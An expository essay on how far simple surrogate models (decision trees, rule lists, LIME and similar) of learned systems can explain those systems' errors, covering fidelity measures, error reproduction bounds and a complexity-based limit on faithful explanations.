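# How far compact surrogate models of learned systems can explain the systems' errors

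## Surrogate models and the errors they are asked to explain

A surrogate model is a simple model that people can inspect to learn about the complicated model it stands in for. Engineers use surrogates in place of slow computer simulations. In machine learning, the complicated model is a learned system, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (often billions of them) that an algorithm has adjusted to fit examples. When such a system makes a mistake, people usually want to know why. A surrogate may describe the system's usual behaviour well without helping to explain the mistake.

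Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network takes inputs such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments, and forecasts the percentage of the loan that the applicant will repay. The bank lends if the forecast is 80 or more. Nobody at the bank can follow the network's arithmetic, so an analyst collects several thousand applications and the network's forecasts for them, then writes a five-rule summary that approximates those forecasts. One rule reads: if the applicant has missed no payment in two years and earns more than three times the yearly instalments, forecast 85.

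The network is the *target model*, f, and the rule list is the *surrogate*, g. The *outcome*, y, is the true or recorded answer that the target model was meant to give, which in this example is what the borrower actually repays. *Error* refers only to a difference between the target model's output and the outcome.

The five rules are typical of what people in the field call an explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an explanation in this sense as a separate model that should replicate most of the original model's behaviour, but objects to the word and would prefer "summaries of predictions". Páez points out in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a surrogate's target is another model, whereas even a crude toy model in the sciences has some phenomenon in the world as its target. Here,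 the five rules model the network, which models borrowers.

Surrogates come in three main kinds. Some are simple models, such as short decision trees or linear formulas, that a researcher fits to the target model's outputs without looking inside it. Others are circuits, versions of the target network cut down to a small subset of parts and connections that supposedly carries out one task. The third kind are replacement models, copies of a network in which researchers swap some components for more interpretable ones trained to imitate them, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did with a language model in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate. In its account, a researcher picks the surrogate from a class of admissible candidates to answer a chosen range of questions about the target,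 and others can judge it by how far its answers differ from the target's own.

### What "why did it fail?" can mean

Suppose the network forecasts 90 for an applicant, the bank lends, and the borrower stops paying after 40 percent. A manager asks why the network failed. The manager might mean at least three different things by this question.

One is what produced the output: which entries in the application, combined in what way, led to 90. This is the job the analyst wrote the rules for, and they may do it well. (They may also do it badly while matching the forecasts. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, which a surrogate could imitate fairly accurately with a rule about race, because race correlates with both. Whether a matching description also names a cause is a further matter.)

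The manager might instead want to know why the forecast was wrong. The network would have produced the forecast of 90 in the same way if the borrower had repaid in full, so explaining how it was produced cannot fully answer this question. A better answer would combine a fact about the network, that it gives great weight to long employment, with a fact about the world, that this borrower's employer of twenty years was about to close.

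Finally, the manager might want to know what change would have prevented the failure. The answer depends on what one is allowed to change. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes counterfactual explanations, which tell people which inputs they could alter to get a better decision, and mentions loans as a natural use. But a change that would alter the decision doesn't necessarily prevent the error. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses a sound applicant whose forecast would have passed 80 with £3,000 more income. The refusal is still a mistake, because the bank should have lent to this person on the income they had. Preventing it would require changing the network, its training data or the information it receives, in a way that moves the output towards the outcome.

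In *Explaining Any ML Model?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) list seven questions that a user, Alice, might ask when her spam filter flags an email. They concluded that existing explanation methods address only one of them, which is how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. This is roughly the question of what produced the output. Why the filter flagged an email that Alice considers legitimate is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing the filter's function with Alice's own. To explain why the filter makes its particular mistakes, Renftle and colleagues point to the choices behind its training, such as how people collected the data and which candidate models they considered. The usual methods can run without any knowledge of those choices. The paper came out before much of the work on the insides of language models,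 so "only one" may now be too harsh, but the distinctions between the questions still hold.

### Error and remainder

The standard measure of a surrogate is its *fidelity*, meaning how closely its outputs match the target model's over a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no outputs, *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity as the share of examples in a given set on which the two models agree. For numerical outputs, researchers use the average squared difference or R², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for (1 is a perfect match). *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that these are the ordinary measures of accuracy, with the black box as the oracle. The calculation therefore treats the target model's outputs as correct and does not use the outcome y.

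A line of algebra shows where y comes back in:

y − g = (y − f) + (f − g)

The f's cancel, so this holds for any three numbers. The left side is how far the surrogate lands from the outcome. The first bracket on the right is the target model's error. The second is the *remainder*, the part of the target model's output that the surrogate does not reproduce. (Some papers call the remainder "error" as well, including Ameisen and colleagues, whose diagrams contain "error nodes" of this sort. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

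For the borrower above, y is 40, f is 90 and g is 85. So the rule list lands 45 points too high, and this splits into an error of −50 and a remainder of +5. Other values of the same three quantities behave quite differently:

| Case | y | f | g | y − g | Error, y − f | Remainder, f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules come close to the network | 40 | 90 | 85 | −45 | −50 | 5 |
| Rules match the network exactly | 40 | 90 | 90 | −50 | −50 | 0 |
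| Rules happen to hit the truth | 40 | 90 | 40 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Same forecasts, loan repaid in full | 100 | 90 | 85 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

A surrogate can explain its target's errors only if it is wrong on the same inputs. In the third row, a rule list that outputs 40 is more accurate about this borrower than the network is, but it is useless for understanding the network's mistake because it does not make that mistake.

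On real data, a surrogate can match a network closely yet predict the true outcomes much less accurately. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. The formula's fidelity to the network, measured as R², was 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the formula only 0.67. A linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, so the surrogate predicted costs less accurately than a model of the same type built without the network.

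Even a remainder of 8 percent can add a lot to the surrogate's error if it tends to have the same sign as the network's error. Squaring the identity and averaging shows that the surrogate's mean squared error equals the network's mean squared error, plus the mean squared remainder, plus twice the average of error times remainder. In Eshbaugh's figures, the first two terms add up to less than the 33 percent of variation that the surrogate misses. If all the scores come from the same records, the third term must therefore be positive, so error and remainder tended to have the same sign. Where the network underestimated a patient's costs, the surrogate tended to underestimate them further.

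### Holding the surrogate fixed

A surrogate's rules alone cannot show which of the network's forecasts were wrong, or why, because a person would learn the same things from them whatever the borrowers went on to do. Suppose the network and its five-rule surrogate are given the same thousand applications in two possible histories. In one, the local economy holds up and nearly everyone repays. In the other, the town's largest employer closes and hundreds of borrowers stop paying. The forecasts, the rule list's outputs and the fidelity are the same in both histories, but the errors differ, as the first and last rows of the table show for a single borrower.

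The argument also works with ordinary lending records, which will contain pairs of applicants with identical entries, one of whom repays and one of whom does not. Because f and g depend only on the entries, each gives both applicants the same number. The surrogate therefore gives the same explanation for the failed forecast as for the successful one.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use the same premise to reach a stronger conclusion. They consider scientists who train an accurate model of a phenomenon, obtain a faithful explanation of the model, and infer from it how the phenomenon works. They argue that this inference fails even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful, because the explanation depends only on the model and not on the structure of the phenomenon. The conclusion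 about errors is easier to reach, since it requires only that the explanation not depend on the outcomes. Better surrogates do not undermine either conclusion. Oh and Jin remark that a circuit-level account of a network is more informative than a list of important inputs, "but it is more informative about the network". In the limiting case, g equals f and the remainder is zero everywhere, but the error is as large as before.

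Surrogates do help people find faults. Oh and Jin discuss a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks trained to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that drive the output, highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers checked this by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks could use the markers to tell the sources apart. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

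Anyone who knows what an X-ray is will be suspicious of a network that relies on the markers, but that suspicion comes from knowing about X-rays, not from the maps. The maps highlighted markers and cloudy patches of lung in the same way, without indicating that the patches were a symptom and the markers an accident of data collection. The suspicion also didn't establish an error, because the networks predicted well on held-out images from the original sources. Outcomes from other hospitals were needed to show that relying on the markers was a failure.

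Another of Eshbaugh's experiments comes fairly close to holding the surrogate fixed in practice. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and almost the same for the top 10 percent of incomes, but the network's root mean square error rose from 0.519 to 0.927. The linear surrogate was further from the true prices than the network by 0.199 in the middle range, but closer by 0.086 among the high incomes. This is not a clean test of the argument, because the inputs changed as well as the outcomes, but fidelity alone would not have revealed either of these changes.

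### Tasks that supply their own answers

The argument does not apply to tasks where the input determines the correct outcome, because it depends on being able to change the outcomes while keeping the inputs fixed. The answer to 36 + 59, for example, is always 95. Similarly, the string alone determines whether its brackets match. They match if a running count, which starts at zero and goes up one for each opening bracket and down one for each closing bracket, never drops below zero and ends at zero. In such cases the task specification determines y for every input, including untried ones.

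This makes errors much easier to explain. If a network answers 85 to 36 + 59, and a surrogate that adds each column separately and drops the carry also gives 85, the remainder is zero. Comparing the surrogate with the method children learn at school shows the exact step where the two differ, which is a fairly complete explanation of why the output is wrong. But the correct answer still comes from the specification. Cipher clerks added without carrying when they used one-time pads, and the rule is a mistake here only because the task was ordinary addition.

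Some tasks have a partial specification that rules out certain outputs. For example, a forecast that a borrower will repay 130 percent of what they owe is wrong whatever the borrower does. But most of what banks and hospitals want from a learned system can only be checked against observed facts.

To explain a target model's errors, a surrogate must reproduce the model's behaviour on the inputs where it fails, and high average fidelity does not guarantee this. In the carrying example, the faulty rule and the correct one give the same answer on 12 + 34 and every other sum without a carry, so any number of such sums would not reveal the fault. Or suppose the bank's network makes the wrong lend-or-refuse decision on 50 applications out of 1,000, and the rule list agrees with it on 950. The rule list then has 95 percent fidelity, but it could agree with the network on every correct decision and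 on none of the mistakes. In that case, the rules would be right about all 1,000 applicants and would explain none of the network's errors.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found that surrogates matched a network less closely near the points they were meant to explain than they did on average. Burger trained the network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 locations where its output was close to fifty-fifty, and fitted a simple surrogate around each one. The mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 within a short distance of the point being explained. With Burger's sampling method, only roughly 4 percent of the sampled points fall that close to the centre, so they hardly affect the average. Inputs on which a good model fails are usually rare too, so a surrogate can also match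 the model poorly on them with little effect on the average.

The other requirement is a source of correct answers besides the surrogate. For sums, that source is the rules of arithmetic. For the borrower who stopped paying, it is the bank's ledger, which has no entries for applicants the bank turned away.

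## Simple models fitted to a system's outputs

The bank's analyst could write the five-rule summary without looking inside the network, just by sending it applications and recording its forecasts. Anyone with the same access can build a surrogate, including a regulator who reaches the model through a web interface. A *global* surrogate is meant to describe the target model across all inputs, while a *local* one describes it only around a particular input.

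### Describing the whole model

Building a global surrogate takes four steps.

1. Choose inputs, either from existing records or by making up artificial ones.
2. Query the target model on each input and record its output.
3. Fit a decision tree, rule list or linear formula to those outputs, just as one would ordinarily fit it to outcomes.
4. Score the fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

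For numerical outputs, the third step usually means choosing, from all the models g of a permitted type and size, the one that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²

In 1995 Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a neural network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of data because each split leaves fewer records to guide the next one. TREPAN generates new inputs and uses the network to label them, so that at least 1,000 examples inform every split. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits that earlier splits impose.

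TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next, by expanding the branch with the highest score. A branch's score is the share of inputs that reach it times the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it gives rare cases low priority. A branch that receives 1 percent of inputs scores 0.01 even if the tree disagrees with the network on all of them. TREPAN would first expand a branch that receives half the inputs and has disagreements on 3 percent of them, because it scores 0.015. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 splits to keep them readable, so growth can stop before it reaches a small region where the network behaves oddly.

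### What a fidelity score guarantees about errors

*Error reproduction* is the share of the target model's wrong answers on which the surrogate gives the same wrong answer. Fidelity puts a floor under it. Let e be the share of inputs that the target model gets wrong, and a the share on which the two models agree. Every error that the surrogate fails to reproduce is a disagreement, so these errors make up at most 1 − a of all inputs, which is (1 − a)/e of the errors. Therefore

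error reproduction ≥ max(0, 1 − (1 − a)/e)

In the previous section's example, the network is wrong on 5 percent of applications and the rules agree with it on 95 percent, so the rules may reproduce none of the network's errors. At 99 percent agreement, they must reproduce at least 80 percent of them. For a given level of agreement, this minimum falls as the target model becomes more accurate. If the model is wrong on only 1 percent of inputs, the minimum is zero even at 99 percent agreement.

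This is the worst case, and real surrogates usually do better. When a task has only two possible answers, one more number gives the exact figure. The models then disagree precisely when one is right and the other is wrong. If w is the share of inputs that the surrogate gets wrong, some counting gives

error reproduction = (e + w − (1 − a)) / 2e

Craven and Shavlik published all three numbers for four tasks: detecting heart disease, inferring a US politician's party from votes, recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and recognising promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins). If we treat each task as a choice between two answers, their averages imply the following.

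| Task | Network wrong (e) | Tree wrong (w) | Fidelity (a) | Guaranteed error reproduction | Actual error reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5% | 18.2% | 94.1% | 62% | 90% |
| Voting | 7.8% | 9.2% | 95.9% | 47% | 83% |
| Protein coding | 5.9% | 8.6% | 92.4% | 0% | 58% |
| Promoters | 9.4% | 12.4% | 85.7% | 0% | 40% |

The heart-disease and protein-coding trees have similar fidelity, at 94 and 92 percent. But the heart-disease tree reproduces nine in ten of its network's errors, while the protein-coding tree reproduces fewer than six in ten. The protein-coding tree gives the right answer on the other four in ten, so it is a poor guide to those mistakes.

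Researchers rarely report directly how often a surrogate reproduces a system's errors, but *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) does. It explains an image classifier with scorecards. For example, a picture earns points for features such as window rows and wheels, and counts as a school bus if it reaches 5 points. Across twenty image classes, the scorecards' agreement with the network averaged 98.4 percent, with equal weight given to images the network accepts and images it rejects. The paper derives the scorecards from a more flexible surrogate, which agreed with the network on 98 percent of its false alarms for beagles and 91 percent of those for school buses.

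These results are good, but they rest on 21 images and 7 images. Most of the rejected images in the main test were also easy, since hardly anything in a random photograph resembles a beagle. When Tredowicz and colleagues took the rejected images from the five classes that the network places closest to the target, fidelity fell to 67 percent for beagles and 85 percent for school buses, probably because the surrogate accepted many lookalikes that the network rejected. A surrogate that accepts nearly every beagle-like dog will match the network's false alarms, but it can't explain why the network accepted those dogs and not the others. Reports of error reproduction should therefore include how often the surrogate makes the same kind of mistake where the target model makes none.

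Anyone who has the true outcomes can easily compute either figure. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes measuring fidelity separately for each class when some classes are rare. Measuring fidelity separately on the target model's wrong answers applies the same idea.

### Fidelity and accuracy can move separately

With numerical outputs there is no agreement rate to put into the bound. Eshbaugh, whose paper appeared in June 2025 and was last revised in February 2026, scores linear surrogates with a *linearity score*:

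λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here g is the best linear approximation to the network, E is the average over inputs, and Var(f(x)) is the variance of the network's outputs. This score is the same as the fidelity R² of the previous section. A score near 0 means the best linear formula approximates the network no better than a constant does.

As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve y = x sin x with a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the curve well, with an R² of 0.98, but the linear surrogate's score, λ, was −0.01. The curve is symmetric about x = 0, so the best straight line through it is flat. An analyst could tell from the low score not to use the surrogate.

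The medical-insurance network from the previous section is a more troubling case, because its score of 0.92 did not indicate a problem. The surrogate failed to explain 33 percent of the variation in costs, compared with 13 percent for the network. An analyst who looked for the network's weaknesses in the surrogate's worst predictions would mostly find errors that the surrogate had introduced.

Eshbaugh's housing experiment tests surrogates under *distribution shift*, where the inputs differ from those the model was fitted on. Among the highest incomes, as the previous section described, fidelity held steady while the network's error grew. In the bottom 10 percent, fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.289, but the network's error barely rose, from 0.519 to 0.548. Someone using falling fidelity to detect trouble in the network would therefore have flagged the cheap houses and missed the growing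 error on the expensive ones.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

A short rule list cannot reproduce every detail of a large network's behavior. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between a surrogate's simplicity, fidelity and coverage, meaning how much of the input space it tries to describe. A surrogate of the same size can match the target model more closely if it covers less of that space. Local surrogates therefore describe the target model only near the input that someone is asking about.

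*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Suppose a classifier sorts internet newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and someone asks why it put a certain post under atheism. LIME makes thousands of variants of the post by removing random sets of words, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The formula uses at most K words, each coded as 1 if present and 0 if removed. The words with the largest coefficients are the explanation.

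Written out, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

In these formulas, x is the original post, z is a variant, and z′ is the same variant written as ones and zeros. D measures the distance between the variant and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Ω penalises complexity. For text, it is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that, so LIME never chooses a longer formula. For images, LIME switches patches of similar pixels on and off instead of words.

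The newsgroup example comes from a real classifier that was 94 percent accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on web pages about the same subjects, which had no such headers, and accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. After they removed many of the suspicious words and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6 percent on the held-out posts but rose to 69 percent on the web pages. Paid volunteers with no training in machine learning could also improve the classifier by crossing out irrelevant words in the explanations. Each improved classifier took three rounds of about 3.6 minutes, with a different person in each round.

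In another experiment with LIME, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong: a husky in snow labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow labelled a husky. At first, 12 students suggested that the classifier might be using snow. After they saw which image patches LIME picked out, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

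The husky example shows a local surrogate explaining an error about as well as it can. The surrogate showed that snow had produced the wrong label, and the students knew the right one because they could see that the animal was a husky. The explanation worked partly because snow occupies patches of the image, which LIME can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give a counterexample, a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". Switching patches on and off cannot reveal that rule, because the tone is in every patch.

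### How near is local?

LIME's weights are meant to make the surrogate fit the system closely near the input in question, but they don't always succeed. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) explain in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that, for tabular data, LIME samples across the whole range of the data and relies on the weights alone to make the fit local. They tried it on a classifier for two interlocking crescents of points. The lines LIME fitted around three points far from each other had similar slopes, although the classifier's boundary ran in different directions near each one, so the surrogates were partly describing the boundary's overall shape.

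One way to make a local surrogate more faithful is to search outwards from the input until the classifier's answer changes, then sample around that point. This gives the surrogate examples of both answers from the nearby part of the decision boundary. Average fidelity close to the explained inputs, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset and from 0.64 to 0.79 on a set of news articles. Narrowing LIME's weights instead raised it only to 0.70 and 0.67, respectively.

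Burger's study of the same crescent shape, which the previous section introduced, offers a way to judge whether a local fidelity score is any good. A mean squared disagreement of 0.05 sounds small, but it might be no better than what one would get by always guessing the same number. Burger therefore defines *target-model skill* by comparison with a reference predictor r:

TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

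D is the mean squared disagreement between the surrogate and the target model over a chosen set of inputs. A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the target perfectly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average output over the samples used for fitting.

The surrogates had a skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the explained point, where they were a modest improvement on predicting a constant. The overall score is higher because most of the samples lie far from that point.

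At the explained points, the average gap between surrogate and network was 0.19. Where the network gave a probability of 0.5, a typical surrogate therefore gave about 0.3 or 0.7. Checking this takes one comparison per explanation, f(x) against g(x), and there seems little excuse for omitting it. A good neighbourhood score doesn't make up for missing the output the surrogate is supposed to explain.

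Even a surrogate that matches the model well may not show which input was responsible for a prediction. In another experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions that a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) made from census records, varying how the surrogate's samples were drawn. Shuffling the columns, so that one person's age might appear with another's occupation, changed the top-ranked feature in 20 percent of cases but hardly changed fidelity on real records. Drawing a fresh sample from the same records changed the top feature in 8 percent of cases. With LIME's own sampling, the top feature differed in 90 percent of cases, though fidelity was also worse and several other things differed.

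The explanation also depends on the choice of method. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared the neighbourhoods that six methods sample around the same input and found them very different. For one census record, LIME and another method, SHAP, gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that the methods address different questions, although all are described as "explaining a prediction", and that users have no way to tell which question is being answered.

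### Fitting the surrogate to the question

If different surrogates suit different questions, one can choose the question first and build a surrogate for it. In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) do this to explain why a model's average prediction has changed, as a bank might want to do when its model's average differs from last year's.

Bewley and colleagues divide people into groups with a decision tree. The model's average prediction is then the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population. When the population changes, this average can change because the groups grow or shrink, which is easy to understand ("more applicants have jobs"). It can also change because the average prediction within a group changes, which means that the tree has missed some relevant difference between people. Bewley and colleagues report the change from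 within groups as "unexplained". They divide the change from group sizes among the tree's splits using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors could change.

The ordinary way to grow a surrogate tree is to look for groups in which the model's outputs are alike. For this question, that is the wrong target. Groups can contain very varied outputs without causing any trouble, provided that the average in each group is the same before and after the change. So Bewley and colleagues grow the tree by minimising a different quantity, which for each group is

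(share before + share after) × |average output before − average output after|

Both approaches were tested on a neural network that predicts diabetes. Its average prediction was 0.083 higher for people with a high family risk than for people with a low one. With ten groups each, the ordinary tree left 73 percent of that difference unexplained and the purpose-built tree left 8.1 percent. The gain was much smaller on a home-loan dataset, but across 250 comparisons between US states and years, purpose-built trees with eight groups left less than 6 percent unexplained on average.

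None of this shows that the diabetes network made a mistake. People with a family history of diabetes are more likely to have it, so a higher average prediction may be correct. SHAPSHIFT explains changes in predictions, which can reflect real changes in the world. Bewley and colleagues say the method would work for any number that can be computed from a record. In principle, that includes the error itself, y − f, if the outcomes are known. They did not try this, but it would be a more direct way to study errors than hoping that a general-purpose surrogate preserves them.

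### Can anyone trust a surrogate on a particular case?

Rudin thinks the whole approach is misguided. If a surrogate agrees with its target 90 percent of the time, a person looking at one explanation doesn't know whether it is among the 10 percent that are wrong. Rudin concludes that people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either. The surrogate also adds a second model to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

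Rudin would rather use a simple model in the first place. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A published model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is about as accurate. If a court used those rules, they would account for every prediction, and anyone could trace a wrong one to the rule that produced it. This approach seems right wherever such a model exists, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain the errors of a system already in use, or of one for which nobody has found a simple equivalent.

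Anyone who can query the target model can check whether a surrogate matches it on a particular case by running both and comparing their outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how faithful each LIME explanation is and showing the user that estimate. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) build a check into their method in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. To explain expensive language models such as GPT-4o, for which LIME might need 1,000 queries per explanation, they ran LIME on a small, cheaper model instead. They first test statistically whether the cheaper model's explanations are good enough for the task as a whole. Then, for each input, they use the explanation only if the two models give the same answer. The explanations that passed had over 90 percent of the fidelity of explanations made directly from the expensive model, at about 11 percent of the cost.

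A surrogate's explanation of an error should be rejected if the surrogate doesn't give the same wrong answer as the target model, however well it scores on average. But a matching answer is weak evidence for the explanation, particularly with yes-or-no outputs, where a coin toss would match half the time. Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study of when open language models can stand in for closed ones, found that agreement on predictions does not imply agreement on which parts of the input mattered. A stronger check is to change the features that the surrogate identifies as important and see whether the target model's output changes as the surrogate predicts.

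A recent experiment shows how important it is to go back to the target model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw in each. Some copies, for instance, predicted too low a risk for a certain subgroup of patients. They asked GPT-6 Astra to audit all 32 models using only queries, without telling it about the flaws. In each run, it wrote a surrogate and listed any problems it found.

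The surrogates were very faithful, with an average R² of 0.976, but they had a median of 128 terms, which is hardly compact. A human analyst's formula with 42 terms averaged 0.959. That formula was mostly additive, with only two interaction terms, so it could not fully represent a flaw confined to patients who meet two or three conditions at once. It still scored at least 0.904 on every model. Missing such a flaw may therefore barely lower R², even when the flaw matters a great deal to the patients it affects.

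The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written for the purpose found all 24. But the language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check against the audited model, 60 percent failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, usually a small step in the output of a tree-based model. About 15 percent of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

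## What a short description has to leave out

Every surrogate in the previous section missed something about its target. Poor methods, such as sampling too far from the input in question, caused some of these omissions, and better methods reduced them. But others may be unavoidable, because a complicated system might have no description that is both short and complete. If so, anyone who uses a short description to explain the system's errors needs to know whether those errors are in the part it leaves out.

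### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. If two million coin tosses are recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the resulting string can print it, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. A program that contains the whole string is then about as short as possible.

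The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a program in one language can begin with a translator for another. No general procedure can compute the complexity, which is a bigger drawback. The length of any program that prints the string is an upper limit, but there might always be a shorter program that nobody has found.

The conditional complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. If x is a list of names and y is the same list in alphabetical order, C(y|x) is small however long the list is, because a short program can sort it. If y is the list of those people's phone numbers, the program has to contain the numbers.

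### The price of complete faithfulness

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) uses this measure to relate an AI system's performance to the length of its explanation. The system takes an input x and gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x), as a language model does. The paper calls an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute those probabilities from it to any desired precision. The system's code together with its full list of weights meets this standard, but a 
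summary such as "It mostly goes by income" does not.

They measure performance by *log-perplexity*, −log Q(y|x), where y is the output that actually belongs with x. This is a measure of surprise. With logarithms to base 2, a system that gave the right output a probability of 1 has a surprise of 0 bits, and one that gave it a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. The theorem is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

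E is the average over inputs and their true outputs, and |e| is the number of characters in the explanation of what the system does on a given input. L is the number of bits per character (7 for plain English text), and c is a constant that does not depend on the system. The average surprise plus the length of the explanation is at least the average complexity of the true outputs, up to a logarithmic term and a constant.

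The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. A standard technique called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding uses the system's probabilities to give every output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. The code for y is about −log Q(y|x) bits long. Someone who has x, the explanation and the code for y can recover y, by computing the probabilities from the explanation, rebuilding the codes and looking up the right one. So the explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, and it can't be shorter than the shortest such program. (The logarithmic term pays for marking where one part ends and the other begins.)

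Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's average surprise is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation needs about 8,000 bits, or 1,140 characters. If engineers reduce the system's average surprise to 500 bits, the explanation needs about 9,500 bits, or 1,350 characters.

A system that performs well in a complex environment therefore can't have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough to understand. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even in a heavily compressed format, so reading its weights would take seven years. A long but repetitive explanation doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone could rewrite it as a short one. Since people rarely want to give up performance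 and usually can't simplify the environment, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

Explaining the system's inner workings doesn't avoid the conflict, because the same theorem applies if one counts the system's internal activity as part of its output.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

The theorem matters most where the right outputs are fixed but follow no short rule. Consider a system that has to predict 1,000 fair coin tosses. It can do no better than give every sequence the same tiny probability, which makes its surprise 1,000 bits. That already matches the complexity of a typical sequence, so "the coin is fair" can be a complete explanation. A system that correctly recites 1,000 digits of phone numbers has no surprise, so its explanation has to contain the digits. Loan repayments depend partly on luck and partly on fixed facts that follow no short rule. Chance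 events, such as an employer closing, add to both the surprise and the complexity, so they don't require a longer explanation.

The theorem is much less restrictive for systems with short outputs. A tiny program can print "lend", so the conditional complexity of a single lending decision is tiny whatever the application contains. Applying the theorem to many applications at once doesn't help much, because the right decisions for 1,000 applicants take up at most about 1,000 bits, or 143 characters, and the bank analyst's five rules are already longer than that. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a five-rule list that matches the network's decisions on all 1,000, although such a list is unlikely. For systems that write essays or draw pictures, the right outputs may be far more complex. Nobody can calculate how complex, and Suzuki and Wang rely on the historical argument that programs wrote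 text poorly until very large models arrived.

The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only completely faithful explanations. It sets no limit on how short an explanation can be if that explanation gets even one probability slightly wrong on one input. Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work, but one of their examples shows how much difference it could make.

A probability distribution can need a long description even when a simple one predicts almost as well. Suppose we have a simple distribution over infinitely many possible outputs, and we move a minute amount of probability from one output to another that only a very long program can produce. The altered distribution now needs a long description too. If it had a short one, a short program could compare the two distributions output by output until it found the one that had gained probability, which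 contradicts our choice of an output that no short program can produce. We can make the difference in how well the two distributions predict as small as we like by moving less probability.

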